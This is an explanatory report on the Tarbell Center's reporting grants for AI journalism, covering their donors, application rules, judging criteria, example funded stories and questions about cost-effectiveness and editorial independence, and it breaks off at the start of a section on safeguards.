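# The Tarbell Center's Reporting Grants for AI Journalism

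## What the grants are and who pays for them

A reporting grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism gives a journalist or small team $1,000 to $20,000 to report one story or project about artificial intelligence for an established news outlet. The money can cover any reporting cost, including the journalist's own time. Freelancers and staff reporters can apply from anywhere in the world. Most of the money goes to written journalism, though Tarbell's call for the summer 2026 round, which the science writers' organization CASW reposted, allowed for other formats.

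The Tarbell Center's case for the grants is mostly about money. In a 2025 fundraising appeal, it argued that few newsrooms can spare the time to investigate frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) or the industry's lobbying. Editors with shrinking staffs assign them to the day's news, so slow, expensive stories don't get done.

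### From a fellowship to a grantmaker

Tarbell began in 2022 as a fellowship for early-career reporters. Its executive director, Cillian Crosson, had gone through Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for new nonprofits, and in 2021 had co-founded the nonprofit Training for Good, which first hosted the fellowship. Early fellows also worked on subjects other than AI. According to an early Tarbell Fellowship fundraising page, one fellow expected to cover global development, another expected to cover nuclear policy, and a third was writing about intimate partner violence for the *New Yorker*.

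For a while Tarbell was not a separate legal entity. It told donors at the time that it operated under the Training for Good name through Players Philanthropy Fund, a Maryland charitable trust that extends its tax-exempt status to smaller projects. Tarbell is now an independent public charity based in San Francisco.

The Tarbell Fellowship is still running, and costs far more per person than a reporting grant. Fellows spend three months in training and nine months in a newsroom, and most receive a salary of $75,000 to $120,000, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page. Residencies give senior writers time and money for longer work on AI. Tarbell also runs Transformer, a publication about AI led by Shakeel Hashim, a former news editor at *The Economist*. In October 2026 Tarbell added institutional grants for whole newsrooms and shows.

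### The donors

Most of the money comes from donors with ties to two overlapping movements, effective altruism and AI safety. Effective altruism took shape around Oxford in about 2010, and its followers try to work out where money or effort will do the most good. Many of them came to believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and that preventing one deserved a large share of their giving. The AI safety movement is a wider group of researchers, nonprofits and donors who work on that danger, some through technical research and some by pressing for regulation.

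Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* gives the fullest public tally of Tarbell's income. It is an entry in a database of AI safety grants that Manifund, a charitable funding platform, compiles from public sources. In autumn 2026, it listed a total of $25,993,457 from eleven funders since 2022.

| Donor | Recorded amount, 2022–26 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
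| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 1% |
| Seven smaller donors | $39,193 | under 1% |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, mainly directs the giving of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its share of the funding, almost nine dollars in ten, is the most important number in the table. It is also the hardest to check, because the database is the only source for about $18.4 million of Coefficient's money.

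One grant, awarded in September 2023, does appear on a donor's own page. *Training for Good* (2023), published by Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, lists it at $999,000. An older Open Philanthropy page lists $575,000, which is outdated because the grantmaker later increased the award. The grant went to Training for Good and covered its general running costs as well as the fellowship. Open Philanthropy filed it under building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, an unusual category for a journalism program.

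Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to him each year. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about $29 million of the $34.33 million that the fund allocated in 2025 went to work on AI. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $783,000 for Tarbell. $200,000 of that was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only as other people gave too. Twelve evaluators rated the applicants in that round, and software converted their ratings into grant amounts. More than half of Tarbell's total, $402,000, came from a simulated evaluator that averages the views of all twelve, which suggests that support for Tarbell was spread across the panel. Manifund's entry also lists a newer grant from Tallinn, for $807,000 in September 2026.

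The other two institutions in the table belong to the same community. The EA Infrastructure Fund supports projects within effective altruism (EA), and the Future of Life Institute describes its work as reducing extreme risks from transformative technologies.

Manifund's total needs two corrections, one downward and one upward. It still includes $28,650 that six people gave through Manifund's website. Tarbell returned that money in September 2026 and stopped using the platform, in protest at Manifund's decision to hire Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Without those gifts, the total is $25,964,807, and the percentages do not change.

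The second correction is of unknown size. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a directory entry, names seven donors who are missing from the database altogether:

- the Casey & Family Foundation
- ACX Grants
- the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund
- Cullen O'Keefe
- Hazel Browne
- the Newman Family Charitable Fund
- the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation

The directory lists the years of these gifts but not the amounts. They would have to total millions of dollars to change Coefficient Giving's share much. The Tarbell Center refuses anonymous donations above $10,000, so there should be no large secret gifts.

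This information is public, and critics have used it. The Washington Examiner article *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* traced the fellowship's main backers to effective altruism and accused them of buying coverage of their own concerns.

### The rounds so far

Tarbell was taking applications for reporting grants on a rolling basis in October 2024. Since then it has held rounds with fixed deadlines, two in 2025 and two in 2026.

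| Deadline | Grant range | Focus areas |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling (October 2024) | $1,000–$15,000 | Four |
| May 31, 2025 | $1,000–$15,000, occasionally more | Five: frontier AI companies; national and international policymaking; AI in governments and militaries; capabilities, safeguards and evaluations; AI's future effects on society |
| September 14, 2025 | $1,000–$15,000 | The same five |
| March 8, 2026 | $1,000–$20,000 | Six, among them frontier AI companies, AI policy, and governments and militaries |
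| July 12, 2026 | $1,000–$20,000 | Six: accountability reporting on frontier AI companies; AI policy and politics; explainers and analysis; AI in government and militaries; labor impacts; AI developments in China |

The maximum grant rose from $15,000 to $20,000 over the winter of 2025–26. *Tarbell Center opens grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2025), published on the trade site Talking Biz News in August 2025, gives the lower limit for the September round. GFMD's *Tarbell AI Reporting Grants*, a listing for media organizations, gives the same limit. *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications* (Roush, 2026), which is about the reporting grants despite its headline, gives the higher limit in late January. The old limit was somewhat flexible. The call for the May 2025 round offered $1,000 to $15,000 "and occasionally more", according to *Tarbell Center providing grants for AI reporting*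 (Roush, 2025).

The number of focus areas grew from four to five to six, but the 2026 revision did more than add one area. i79 Media's *Tarbell grants of $1,000 to $15,000 for artificial intelligence reporting* lists the five areas for May 2025. Two of them have no exact counterpart in the July 2026 list in Roush's *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (2026). One covered what AI systems can do and how well their safeguards hold, and the other covered how AI might reshape society in the future. The newer list has a broad category for explainers and analysis, which could include either subject, and separate categories for labor and China. A reporter pitching a story about layoffs or a Chinese laboratory now has an obvious category for it, which the 2025 list didn't offer.

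No new round appears to have opened between the July deadline and early December 2026. This is weak evidence that the program is ending, because the previous autumn was similar. After the September 2025 deadline, Talking Biz News did not carry the next call until January 27. Tarbell's website also still listed reporting grants alongside the new institutional ones in October 2026. Judging by the dates of the calls, applicants have had four to six weeks between announcement and deadline, so it helps to have a pitch partly prepared before a round opens.

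### How much Tarbell has awarded

Few figures are public, and the two that people are most likely to find look incompatible. In its 2025 appeal, the Tarbell Center said it planned to distribute $350,000 in reporting grants that year. In October, Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that Tarbell had committed a total of about $400,000 over the past four years. If both are right, the two rounds of 2026 and everything before 2025 totaled about $50,000.

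The first figure is a budget for one program in one calendar year, and Tarbell published it with more than three months of that year left. In the same appeal, Tarbell wrote of scaling the grants program from $400,000 a year to $800,000 a year in 2026, so its own baseline figures differ slightly.

The second figure, $400,000, is supposed to be a running total. It comes from an article that the website The Media Copilot drafted with AI and had a human edit, based on a report in Semafor. According to the article, the money went largely to programs for early-career journalists and to individual reporting projects. That total can't include the fellowship, because Tarbell had made 25 fellowship placements by September 2025. Even at $20,000 each, those would have cost $500,000, and the stipend at the time went as high as $70,000. So the figure most likely counts the small grants to journalists,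 which the article describes as $1,000 to $20,000 each. The "four years" then refers to Tarbell's age, since the earliest known call for reporting grants is only about two years old.

By its own count, Tarbell had funded "25+" projects through the grants by September 2025. Twenty-five grants at the full $15,000 would total $375,000, and many were presumably smaller. Tarbell may well have spent less in 2025 than it planned, so a total of about $400,000 by late 2026 is possible, though that would put 2026 spending far below the planned $800,000. Alternatively, someone may have mistaken the yearly $400,000 in Tarbell's appeal for a total. It is safest to say that Tarbell has reportedly committed about $400,000 in reporting grants, and that this figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

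On any of these readings, the reporting grants are a small part of Tarbell's work. $400,000 is less than 2% of the money Manifund has on record.

### The institutional grants

*AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) broke the news on October 4, 2026, that Tarbell would start giving money directly to newsrooms. A year earlier, Tarbell had planned a $500,000 pilot for this. The fund it announced will spend at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Most awards will be between $50,000 and $500,000, though a few may be worth millions.

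The first two recipients have ties to NPR, the American public radio network. "Machine Gods", a twice-weekly video show that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make in partnership with NPR, gets $480,000. NPR's Power and Influence team gets $250,000 to cover how AI interacts with politics and money. The "Machine Gods" award alone is larger than the reported total for all reporting grants to date.

Institutional grants differ from reporting grants in what they fund as well as in size. A journalist applying for a reporting grant proposes a particular story, and Tarbell decides whether to fund it. An institutional grant pays for a desk, an investigative unit or a series whose staff will choose their stories later, and the newsroom makes all the editorial decisions, according to Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*. Tarbell also names priorities for institutional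 grants, and several match the July list for reporting grants, including frontier AI companies, labor and China. Lobbying and campaign finance, AI incidents, and AI's "transformative potential" are listed separately, while governments and militaries, which are on the July list, are omitted.

Newsrooms and media ventures have until December 11, 2026 to apply in the current round. A freelancer with a single story to report would have to wait for the next round of reporting grants.

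## How to apply and how applications are judged

To apply for a reporting grant, a journalist first sends Tarbell a pitch and a budget. If the selection panel likes the story, the journalist then needs a letter from an editor before Tarbell pays anything. The rules described below are from March and July 2026, and Tarbell could change the details for its next round.

### Who can apply

Freelancers can apply, as can staff reporters, editors and producers. Applicants can live anywhere, but Ogar (2024) writes in *Tarbell Grants 2024 for Journalists Interested in Artificial Intelligence (up to $15,000)*, a summary of the October 2024 call, that they must qualify under "legal restrictions and compliance measures". That probably refers to sanctions and to the checks a US charity makes before it sends money abroad. Reposts of the 2026 calls leave the condition out, but it presumably still applies.

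According to GFMD's *Original reporting on artificial intelligence and its impacts grant*, a listing of the July 2026 call, Tarbell "tends to only fund" journalists who have already written at least one piece like the one they are proposing. Tarbell particularly encourages investigative reporters to apply. A background in AI or technology reporting is desirable but not mandatory.

Taken together, these preferences suggest that the kind of reporting matters more than the subject. Someone who once used contracts and court filings to investigate a hospital chain looks like a better candidate for an investigation of AI contracts than someone who has written fifty short articles about chatbots. (GFMD's listing also limits eligibility to cross-border teams researching European animal welfare. GFMD must have copied that line from another grant, and applicants can ignore it.)

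"Tends to" leaves a little room for exceptions, but a beginner shouldn't count on being one. The Tarbell Fellowship is partly for beginners, but many of them can't use it either, because it is full-time, its partner newsrooms are in the US, the UK and Hong Kong, and the Tarbell Center warns that visa sponsorship is uncommon. Applications for the 2027–28 fellowship closed on November 22, 2026. For a new reporter in Nairobi, for example, the more realistic route is to publish one comparable story at a smaller outlet and then apply for a grant.

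### The pitch and the budget

In the March 2026 round, each applicant could submit up to three pitches, and journalists could apply as a team, according to *The Tarbell AI Reporting Grants*, a summary of the call on the writers' website Creative Writing News. Podcasts, newsletters and short documentaries were eligible if they met journalistic standards. The July call also allowed several pitches.

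According to Creative Writing News, the grants can cover the journalist's time, travel, field reporting, data purchases, API usage and anything else the story needs. API usage means the fees that AI companies charge for running their models through a program instead of a chat window. These fees would matter to a reporter who wanted to ask a model the same question several thousand times.

Pay for time is the most valuable item on the list for a freelancer, who otherwise has to live on whatever the outlet pays for the finished piece. It is unclear from the reposted calls whether a grant can reimburse a newsroom for a staff reporter's salary, so an editor who is counting on that should ask Tarbell first.

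Tarbell aims to evaluate applications within four weeks of the deadline, according to Otoibhi's article on the July round, *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting*. For that round, the four weeks ended on August 9, almost ten weeks after the call appeared on Talking Biz News, so the grants are a poor fit for a story that has to run next month.

### The letter of interest

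Applicants don't need an outlet when they apply, though Tarbell encourages them to have one. According to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants, successful applicants in the March round must secure an outlet or a letter of interest before Tarbell releases the money. Creative Writing News says only that they "may need" a letter, but it is safer to plan for the stricter rule.

In a letter of interest, an editor says the outlet wants to consider the story but doesn't promise to publish it, so Tarbell may pay for work that never runs.

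This order helps freelancers pitch to editors, because a story is much cheaper for an outlet when a grant will cover the travel and most of the reporting time. But an applicant can also win over the panel and still lose the money for lack of an editor. Applying without an outlet probably hurts the application too, because the panel considers how many people a story will reach and has to guess if nobody knows where it will appear. The letter is optional at first, but I think it still matters.

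The outlet must also be able to accept grant funding. fundsforNGOs doesn't explain what that involves, but at a minimum the outlet must be willing to publish work that an outside organization helped pay for. An editor may like a story but be bound by a policy that forbids this, so it helps for freelancers to ask in their first email.

### The four criteria

The panel judges applications on potential impact, reach, journalistic experience and feasibility. Neither Creative Writing News nor fundsforNGOs gives weights for these criteria, so it isn't clear whether a famous outlet can make up for a weak plan.

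Impact is the easiest of the four criteria to satisfy. In March, Tarbell wanted stories that help the public understand the risks, opportunities and social implications of AI, and nearly any serious article on the subject does that. Tarbell asked for more in an early call, listed in GFMD's *Grants for Original Reporting on Artificial Intelligence and Its Impacts*, which included the hope that stories would lead to "meaningful change in the world", for example by drawing attention to a neglected harm or prompting a new policy. Under the newer wording, a good explainer could plausibly do as well as an exposé.

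Judging applications on reach favors journalists who already have access to big publications. Tarbell prefers established outlets that have large audiences and that decision-makers read. A specialist publication with only a few thousand readers might still do well if those readers work in government, but a local newspaper would struggle on both audience size and influence. If a county paper wanted to investigate a data center being built nearby, a national magazine proposing the same story would have the advantage, even though the paper's reporters may know the story best and its readers will live with the result. The paper could get around this by publishing jointly with a larger outlet.

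The experience criterion works much like the eligibility rule: the closer the earlier work is to the proposed story, the better.

Feasibility means a realistic budget and a clear reporting plan, including a timeline. This criterion favors stories that are already partly reported, because a journalist with two sources and a set of documents can say what the next 20 days will involve. A journalist who only suspects that a company is hiding something can't do this, even if the suspicion is right and the story would matter more. Some of the best investigations of frontier AI companies probably start with such a suspicion. A reporter at that stage might ask for a small grant to do the early work, since awards start at $1,000.

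One older criterion is missing from the 2026 lists. The early call favored "neglected stories", those that nobody would otherwise publish, and had no separate criterion for feasibility. (GFMD gives that call a deadline of June 2023, more than a year before the earliest round described above. Its wording is so close to the October 2024 call that the date may be a mistake. If it is correct, the grants are older than they look.)

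The change could matter quite a bit, because a wealthy newspaper that could afford the story anyway would do badly on a test of neglect but well on a test of reach. The websites reposting the call may simply have shortened it, or the panel may still consider neglect when it judges impact. Tarbell justifies the grants by arguing that newsrooms can't afford this kind of reporting, so applicants should explain why the story won't get done without the money, even if the form doesn't require it.

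### The selection panel

Creative Writing News names five panel members for the March 2026 round:

- Casey Newton, founder of the technology newsletter Platformer and then co-host of the podcast *Hard Fork*
- Timothy B. Lee, editor of the newsletter Understanding AI
- Shakeel Hashim of Transformer
- Sharon Weinberger, who edits *The Wall Street Journal*'s coverage of national security and foreign policy
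- Scott Rosenberg, who was previously Axios's managing editor for technology

The call described the panel as independent, although Hashim runs Tarbell's own publication and Newton's new show has since received an institutional grant. Tarbell may have changed the panel's members for the July round.

All five are experienced and know the subject, so a vague or overhyped AI pitch is unlikely to impress them. Four are on the list for their work on technology or AI, and none has a listed job that is mainly about labor, one of the six focus areas. All five made their names, or now work, at English-language publications, so an applicant who plans to publish in Indonesian, for example, should probably add a few lines on who reads the outlet and why it matters there.

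Much less is known about how the panel works. The reposted calls don't explain how members score applications, whether all five read every pitch, or who decides when they disagree. It is also unclear whether the panel makes the final decisions or recommends applications to Tarbell's staff. That matters for judging how independent the choice of stories is from the donors.

Applicants can't calculate their odds because no acceptance rate appears to be public, and the Tarbell Center didn't give the number of applications in its 2025 appeal. The $350,000 that Tarbell planned to spend in 2025 would pay for 23 grants at the $15,000 maximum, or 35 grants averaging $10,000. So Tarbell probably made a few dozen awards at most that year, and journalists anywhere in the world could apply.

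### An example budget

In this invented example, a freelance reporter in the US wants to find out how a Brazilian state came to use an American company's AI model to screen welfare claims, and whether the system has cut off people entitled to benefits.

| Cost | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter's time | $7,000 | 20 days at $350: six on records, five in Brazil, five on other interviews and analysis, four on writing and checking |
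| Travel | $1,800 | Flights $900, lodging $650, local transport $250 |
| Records and data | $900 | Company filings, procurement data, copying fees |
| Translation | $600 | Two days with an interpreter at $300 |
| **Total** | **$10,300** | |

This request is for a little over half of the $20,000 maximum, and Tarbell allows every type of cost in it. The plan does fairly well on feasibility because each expense corresponds to a step in the reporting. Its weak point is that the state may refuse to release the contract, in which case six days of work may produce very little. The pitch should explain what the reporter would do then. Interviews with people who lost their benefits might still be enough to support the story.

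The story has clear potential impact because people may have wrongly lost money they live on, and other governments may be considering similar systems. But the budget doesn't strengthen the application on reach or experience. The application would be competitive if the reporter had a letter from a national magazine and one earlier investigation built on government records. The same $10,300 plan would look much weaker if the reporter had written only opinion columns and planned to publish in a personal newsletter.

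Applicants have little reason to cut the 20 days to ten to make the project look cheaper. A low price does not help an application on any of the four criteria, and a panel of editors will know roughly how long an investigation takes.

### Why a pitch might fail

Tarbell doesn't appear to have published its reasons for rejecting applications, so this part is inferred from the rules. Apart from the lack of a willing editor, three problems seem likely to get a pitch rejected.

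Many pitches probably describe a topic instead of a story. The March call suggested directions such as how AI companies test their models for safety, how AI is affecting particular professions, and the environmental footprint of AI systems. A pitch that only repeats one of these gives the panel no plan to assess. The first topic becomes a story when the reporter can name a company, a model it released, and former testers willing to describe what the company skipped.

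A lack of comparable work can weaken an expert's application as well as a beginner's. A researcher may understand AI better than anyone on the panel but have published only commentary. If that researcher proposes a six-month investigation, Tarbell has no earlier investigation to judge by. An explainer would be a more natural first application.

Another problem is a budget that doesn't match the plan. If the Brazil pitch promised reporting from three distant cities, $1,800 for travel would suggest that the reporter hadn't thought it through. Asking for the full $20,000 when the plan adds up to $10,300 would make the request look inflated.

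### How the Pulitzer Center's grants compare

The Pulitzer Center, a US nonprofit that supports journalism, also gives grants to staff and freelance journalists worldwide for reporting on AI. These grants differ most from Tarbell's in what they can pay for. According to the Pulitzer Center's call for proposals, *AI Reporting Grants*, they cover a project's "hard costs" but not equipment purchases or, except in some yearlong fellowships, staff salaries.

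The call has no specific rule on a freelancer's own time, but "hard costs" usually means out-of-pocket expenses, so the reporter's $7,000 in the Brazil budget probably wouldn't qualify. That leaves $3,300 for travel, records and translation, or 32% of the total. The reporter would have to get the rest from the outlet's fee or go without it. For a staff reporter on salary, whose main expenses are travel and an interpreter, the two programs are worth about the same.

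The Pulitzer Center is much faster than Tarbell. It takes proposals at any time and usually replies within one or two weeks, while a reporter who missed Tarbell's July deadline was still waiting for a new round in early December. The Pulitzer Center limits the basic project description to 250 words, but it also asks for a detailed distribution plan. Applicants need letters of commitment at the start from the outlets that will publish the work, which are harder to get from an editor than letters of interest.

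The two funders also tend to favor different stories. The Pulitzer Center wants reporting centered on the people AI systems directly affect, and it particularly welcomes proposals from the Global South. Its list of subjects includes how governments buy algorithmic systems, so the Brazil story would suit it very well. An investigation of safety testing inside OpenAI would suit Tarbell better, since one of its focus areas is frontier AI companies.

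The Pulitzer Center has different donors, which may matter to an editor who is wary of Tarbell's. The Open Society Foundations, Wellspring Philanthropic Fund and Luminate support its AI Accountability Network, which includes these grants. The network also has a ten-month fellowship for longer projects. According to the Pulitzer Center's *AI Accountability Network*, the fellowship supported 35 journalists reporting in 29 countries over its first four cohorts.

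A freelancer might be able to combine the two programs, asking the Pulitzer Center to cover the $3,300 in expenses and Tarbell to pay the $7,000 for their time. Both funders and the outlet would need to agree to the arrangement.

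## The stories the grants have paid for

In its September 2025 fundraising appeal, the Tarbell Center named three of the at least 25 projects it had funded by then: an investigation of AI's energy use in *MIT Technology Review*, a story about the weapons company Anduril for POLITICO and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, and an explainer in *Le Monde*. Tarbell's website has a longer list, according to Roush. Tarbell picked these three to impress donors, so they are probably better than the average funded story.

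Readers can usually recognize a funded story by its disclosure line. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an attack on Tarbell, quotes the line as "supported by a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism". Stories by Tarbell fellows are easy to confuse with grant-funded stories. The best-known example is NBC News's 2025 report on OpenAI's legal threats against its nonprofit critics, which a fellow wrote, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025).

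### AI's energy use

Casey Crownhart and James O'Donnell, senior reporters at *MIT Technology Review*, spent six months investigating how much energy AI uses to answer a question or make an image or a video. They published the main story, "We did the math on AI's energy footprint", in May 2025 as part of a larger project that Tarbell calls "Power Hungry".

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all refused to share useful figures, as the software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog. So the reporters worked out estimates for Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and run. They also spoke to two dozen experts and went through hundreds of pages of data and reports, according to Futurism.

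A small Llama model used about 57 joules to answer a question, or 114 including cooling and the data center's other needs. The other figures below, from Willison and from Energy Central, a website for the power industry, show how much energy use depends on the model and the task.

| Task | Energy (joules) | Same as running a microwave for |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from a small model (Llama 3.1 8B) | 114 | A tenth of a second |
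| Answer from a large model (Llama 3.1 405B) | 6,706 | Eight seconds |
| Five-second video | 3,400,000 | More than an hour |

One short video uses as much energy as about 500 answers from the large model, so someone who only types questions uses very little.

According to the story, US data centers used about 200 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly as much as Thailand. By 2028, AI alone could use up to 326 terawatt-hours a year, enough to power 22% of American households.

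A Bowdoin College *Environmental Brief* repeats the story's estimate that ChatGPT used a little over 1,000 joules per prompt. At a billion typed prompts a day, that comes to 109 gigawatt-hours a year, or about one three-thousandth of the 2028 forecast. Most of the growth would therefore have to come from far more use, or from uses that take more energy, such as video.

Critics liked the estimates more than the framing. Masley, in *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, called the new figures "really useful", partly because they included the energy data centers use beyond the chips, but found some of the framing very misleading. Willison objected to a passage saying that AI had led data centers to double their electricity use between 2017 and 2023. ChatGPT only came out in November 2022, so most of that growth happened before the generative AI boom.

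*Power Hungry* was a finalist for a technology reporting prize at the Online Journalism Awards. According to the awards' description of the project, which reads like the magazine's own entry, OpenAI and Google later released numbers in line with the reporters' estimates, and this validated the work.

That is true of OpenAI's number, but the test isn't very demanding. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, a figure quoted in Joshi's *Big tech’s selective disclosure masks AI’s real climate impact*. That is 1,224 joules, close to the story's estimate for ChatGPT, but the reporters had taken that estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The reporters' own figures for Llama ran from 114 to 6,706 joules, a 59-fold range that would have included almost any plausible number.

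The findings for text have held up reasonably well. More than a year later, the Epoch AI guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) also concluded that a single chatbot query uses less energy than many people fear.

The only evidence that the story pushed OpenAI to publish its figure is that Altman's post followed within weeks. Joshi's explanation is that technology companies now prefer to release a few selected numbers rather than leave the subject to their critics. If Joshi is right, critical coverage in general, including this story, may have put pressure on OpenAI. That still wouldn't be enough to credit Tarbell's grant with the result.

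### Anduril and the Paris summit

The second story, *AI weapons for Westminster?* (McIntyre and Siddons, 2025), appeared in POLITICO on July 23, 2025, and covers Anduril's push for business in Britain. Anduril is an American maker of drones and autonomous weapons, founded in 2017 with backing from Peter Thiel, the Republican donor who co-founded the data company Palantir.

This story is the only one of the three that clearly fits Tarbell's focus area on AI in governments and militaries. It is also a good test of whether the grants go to neglected subjects, because other British outlets were already covering Anduril. In December 2024, The Ferret, an investigative outlet, reported that the Edinburgh investment firm Baillie Gifford had invested in the company's £1.2 billion fundraising round. Byline Times (2025) repeated this in a March article on Anduril and British defense, four months before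 the POLITICO story.

openDemocracy's *Anduril*, published in 2026, used a government briefing note to question how British the company Anduril was. The UK government had called the company "Anglo-American" when announcing a £30 million deal to supply drones to Ukraine, but according to the note it had only about 40 staff, apparently meaning those in Britain.

So Anduril's British business would have received some attention without the Tarbell story, and it would be hard to call the subject neglected. That doesn't make the story redundant, because reporters covering the same company can find very different things, and two outlets thought the story worth running.

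The third story, "How to evaluate the safety of artificial intelligence models", ran in *Le Monde* around the time of the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. It is the closest of the three to the concerns of Tarbell's donors. Safety evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it could help someone cause serious harm. Companies and governments increasingly rely on them, but few readers know how they work.

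Unlike an investigation, an explainer like this doesn't have to uncover anything, so its value depends mostly on who reads it and how clear it is. The timing probably helped, since the summit brought political leaders and AI executives to Paris, where *Le Monde* is based.

### How typical the three stories are

Pairs of reporters wrote two of the three stories, and at least one pair was on staff. All three ran in outlets with national or international audiences, which fits Tarbell's stated preference for reach. None is mainly about labor, China or lobbying. The absence of labor and China is unsurprising, because Tarbell didn't list them as separate focus areas until 2026.

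The lack of a lobbying story among those Tarbell chose to show donors is more surprising, because its appeal gave lobbying as a main example of what newsrooms miss. The appeal mentioned the fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and the pro-AI political group Leading the Future. The other 22 or more projects may well include lobbying stories.

None of the three stories looks favorable to the AI industry, and none is critical of the AI safety movement. Tarbell may still have funded stories of either kind, because these are only three hand-picked examples. One of the three is about electricity and another is about a defense contractor, so the grants pay for more than stories about AI taking over the world.

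The appeal lists Bloomberg, *The Guardian* and *Time* as places where Tarbell has put fellows, so they belong in a count of outlets for grant stories only if a grant story also ran there. Tarbell's claim to have supported "50+" journalists combines the fellowship, the grants and the residencies, so it isn't a count of grant recipients.

Tarbell also told donors that it aims to support 10,000 high-quality stories by 2030, across all its programs. The grants can fund only a small part of that. Even at $7,600 a story, funding all 10,000 through grants would cost $76 million, almost three times what Tarbell is known to have received since 2022. Most of the stories would have to come from fellows, who can write dozens of articles during a placement.

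### The average of $7,600 a story

The $7,600 figure comes from The Dossier, which attributes it to Tarbell's "own public accounting" but doesn't show a calculation. The best available check is the number of grants it implies.

| Spending figure | Amount | Grants at $7,600 each |
|---|---|---|
| Planned for 2025 | $350,000 | 46 |
| Reported total to October 2026 | $400,000 | 53 |
| Planned for 2026 | $800,000 | 105 |

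The middle row fits best. Tarbell had funded at least 25 projects by September 2025 and has held more rounds since, so a total of about 53 by late 2026 would be unsurprising.

Together, Tarbell's planned budgets would have paid for about 150 grants in two years, far more than its early count suggests. This is another sign that Tarbell spent less than it planned.

Dividing the $350,000 budget by the 25 projects is a poor way to estimate the average grant, because the budget also covers grants that Tarbell had yet to make and the 25 projects include any from before 2025. The result is $14,000 per project, nearly double The Dossier's figure.

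An average of $7,600 is plausible anyway. It is about half the old $15,000 maximum and 38% of the new $20,000 one, which is roughly what you would expect if some journalists ask for a few thousand dollars and others for the limit.

The average Tarbell grant is reportedly about $7,600. That figure comes from The Dossier, a hostile source, but it is consistent with the reported total. The Dossier describes it as what Tarbell pays journalists for every article, which is misleading because grants also cover travel, data and other costs, and one grant can produce more than one article. "Power Hungry", for example, included a main investigation and other stories on the effects of the AI boom. If Tarbell's average is per project, the cost per article is lower.

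### Would the stories have appeared anyway?

In 2024, Tarbell was "keen to fund stories and investigations that will not otherwise be published", according to Ogar's summary of the call. A journalist without a letter from an editor could have the story considered for Transformer or get Tarbell's help pitching it elsewhere.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, is less sure that the money is needed. In a November 2025 review that Manifund reproduces, he wrote that he wasn't sure the field needed more investment, because there was "a lot more tech reporting and more every day". He never had trouble finding material. This was a mild doubt, since he also called Tarbell "pretty unique" and was fine with other people giving it more money. (He described the grants as sponsoring "article placement", which isn't quite right. Tarbell pays for the reporting, and an editor still has to want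 the story.)

Mowshowitz and Tarbell could both be right. A newsletter writer can have more articles than he can read while almost nobody is spending three months reporting on a company's safety testing. Tarbell argued in its appeal that even a good technology desk tends to put model releases and funding deals first.

Tarbell's argument is about newsrooms in general, and a newsroom that is short of money can still publish a particular story without a grant. On this point, the three named stories are not the strongest evidence for the grants. *MIT Technology Review* had two senior reporters on the energy project for six months, which would be a year of one person's time if they had worked on nothing else. At $75,000, the lowest salary most Tarbell fellows now receive, a $15,000 grant would cover a fifth of that year. The size of the actual grant isn't public, and the reporters presumably had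 other work, but the magazine probably paid most of the cost and might well have done the story anyway.

Without a grant, *Le Monde* would surely still have covered a major AI summit in Paris, though perhaps not with this explainer. The Anduril story is harder to judge, because investigations by small teams cost more than most newsrooms like to spend, but several outlets were clearly interested in the company.

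A grant can improve a story that would have run anyway. It might pay for another month of reporting, or for a trip so the reporter can see things firsthand instead of relying on phone calls. This benefit is smaller than the one Tarbell described in 2024, and readers can't see it in the finished article.

The best evidence of the grants' effect on what gets published would come from the applications that Tarbell turned down. The selection panel must have almost funded many pitches. Tarbell could check what share of those were published within a year or so, and compare it with the share for pitches that barely won a grant. The two groups should be similar in quality, so a large difference in publication rates would mostly be due to the money.

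Suppose 18 of 20 pitches that narrowly won grants were published, as were 8 of 20 that narrowly missed. The grants would then have added about ten stories. At $7,600 each, the 20 grants would have cost $152,000, or $15,200 per additional story. If 16 of the rejected pitches had been published anyway, the cost would be $76,000 per additional story, and Mowshowitz's doubt would look much stronger.

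With only a few dozen grants, the result would be rough, and it would miss any improvement in stories that would have run without a grant. Tarbell could learn about part of that improvement by asking editors, before it announces its decisions, what they would do without the grant. Their answers then would be more useful than ones given in gratitude after publication. It would also help to know how often the outlet had already assigned the story when the reporter applied.

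Tarbell already has most of what it needs for this comparison, since it holds the rejected pitches and any letters of interest that came with them, but it doesn't appear to have published one. Marcus Abramovitch, one of the donors whose money Tarbell later returned, worried in 2025 that it hadn't been very cost-effective as it grew, but admitted he hadn't done many calculations.

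## Whether the journalism is independent of the funders

Donors give money to Tarbell, which awards reporting grants to journalists, whose stories then go to editors at outlets. Tarbell's rules for each step make it hard for a donor to change the text of a story, but they do much less to limit donors' influence over which stories get funded.

### The safeguards

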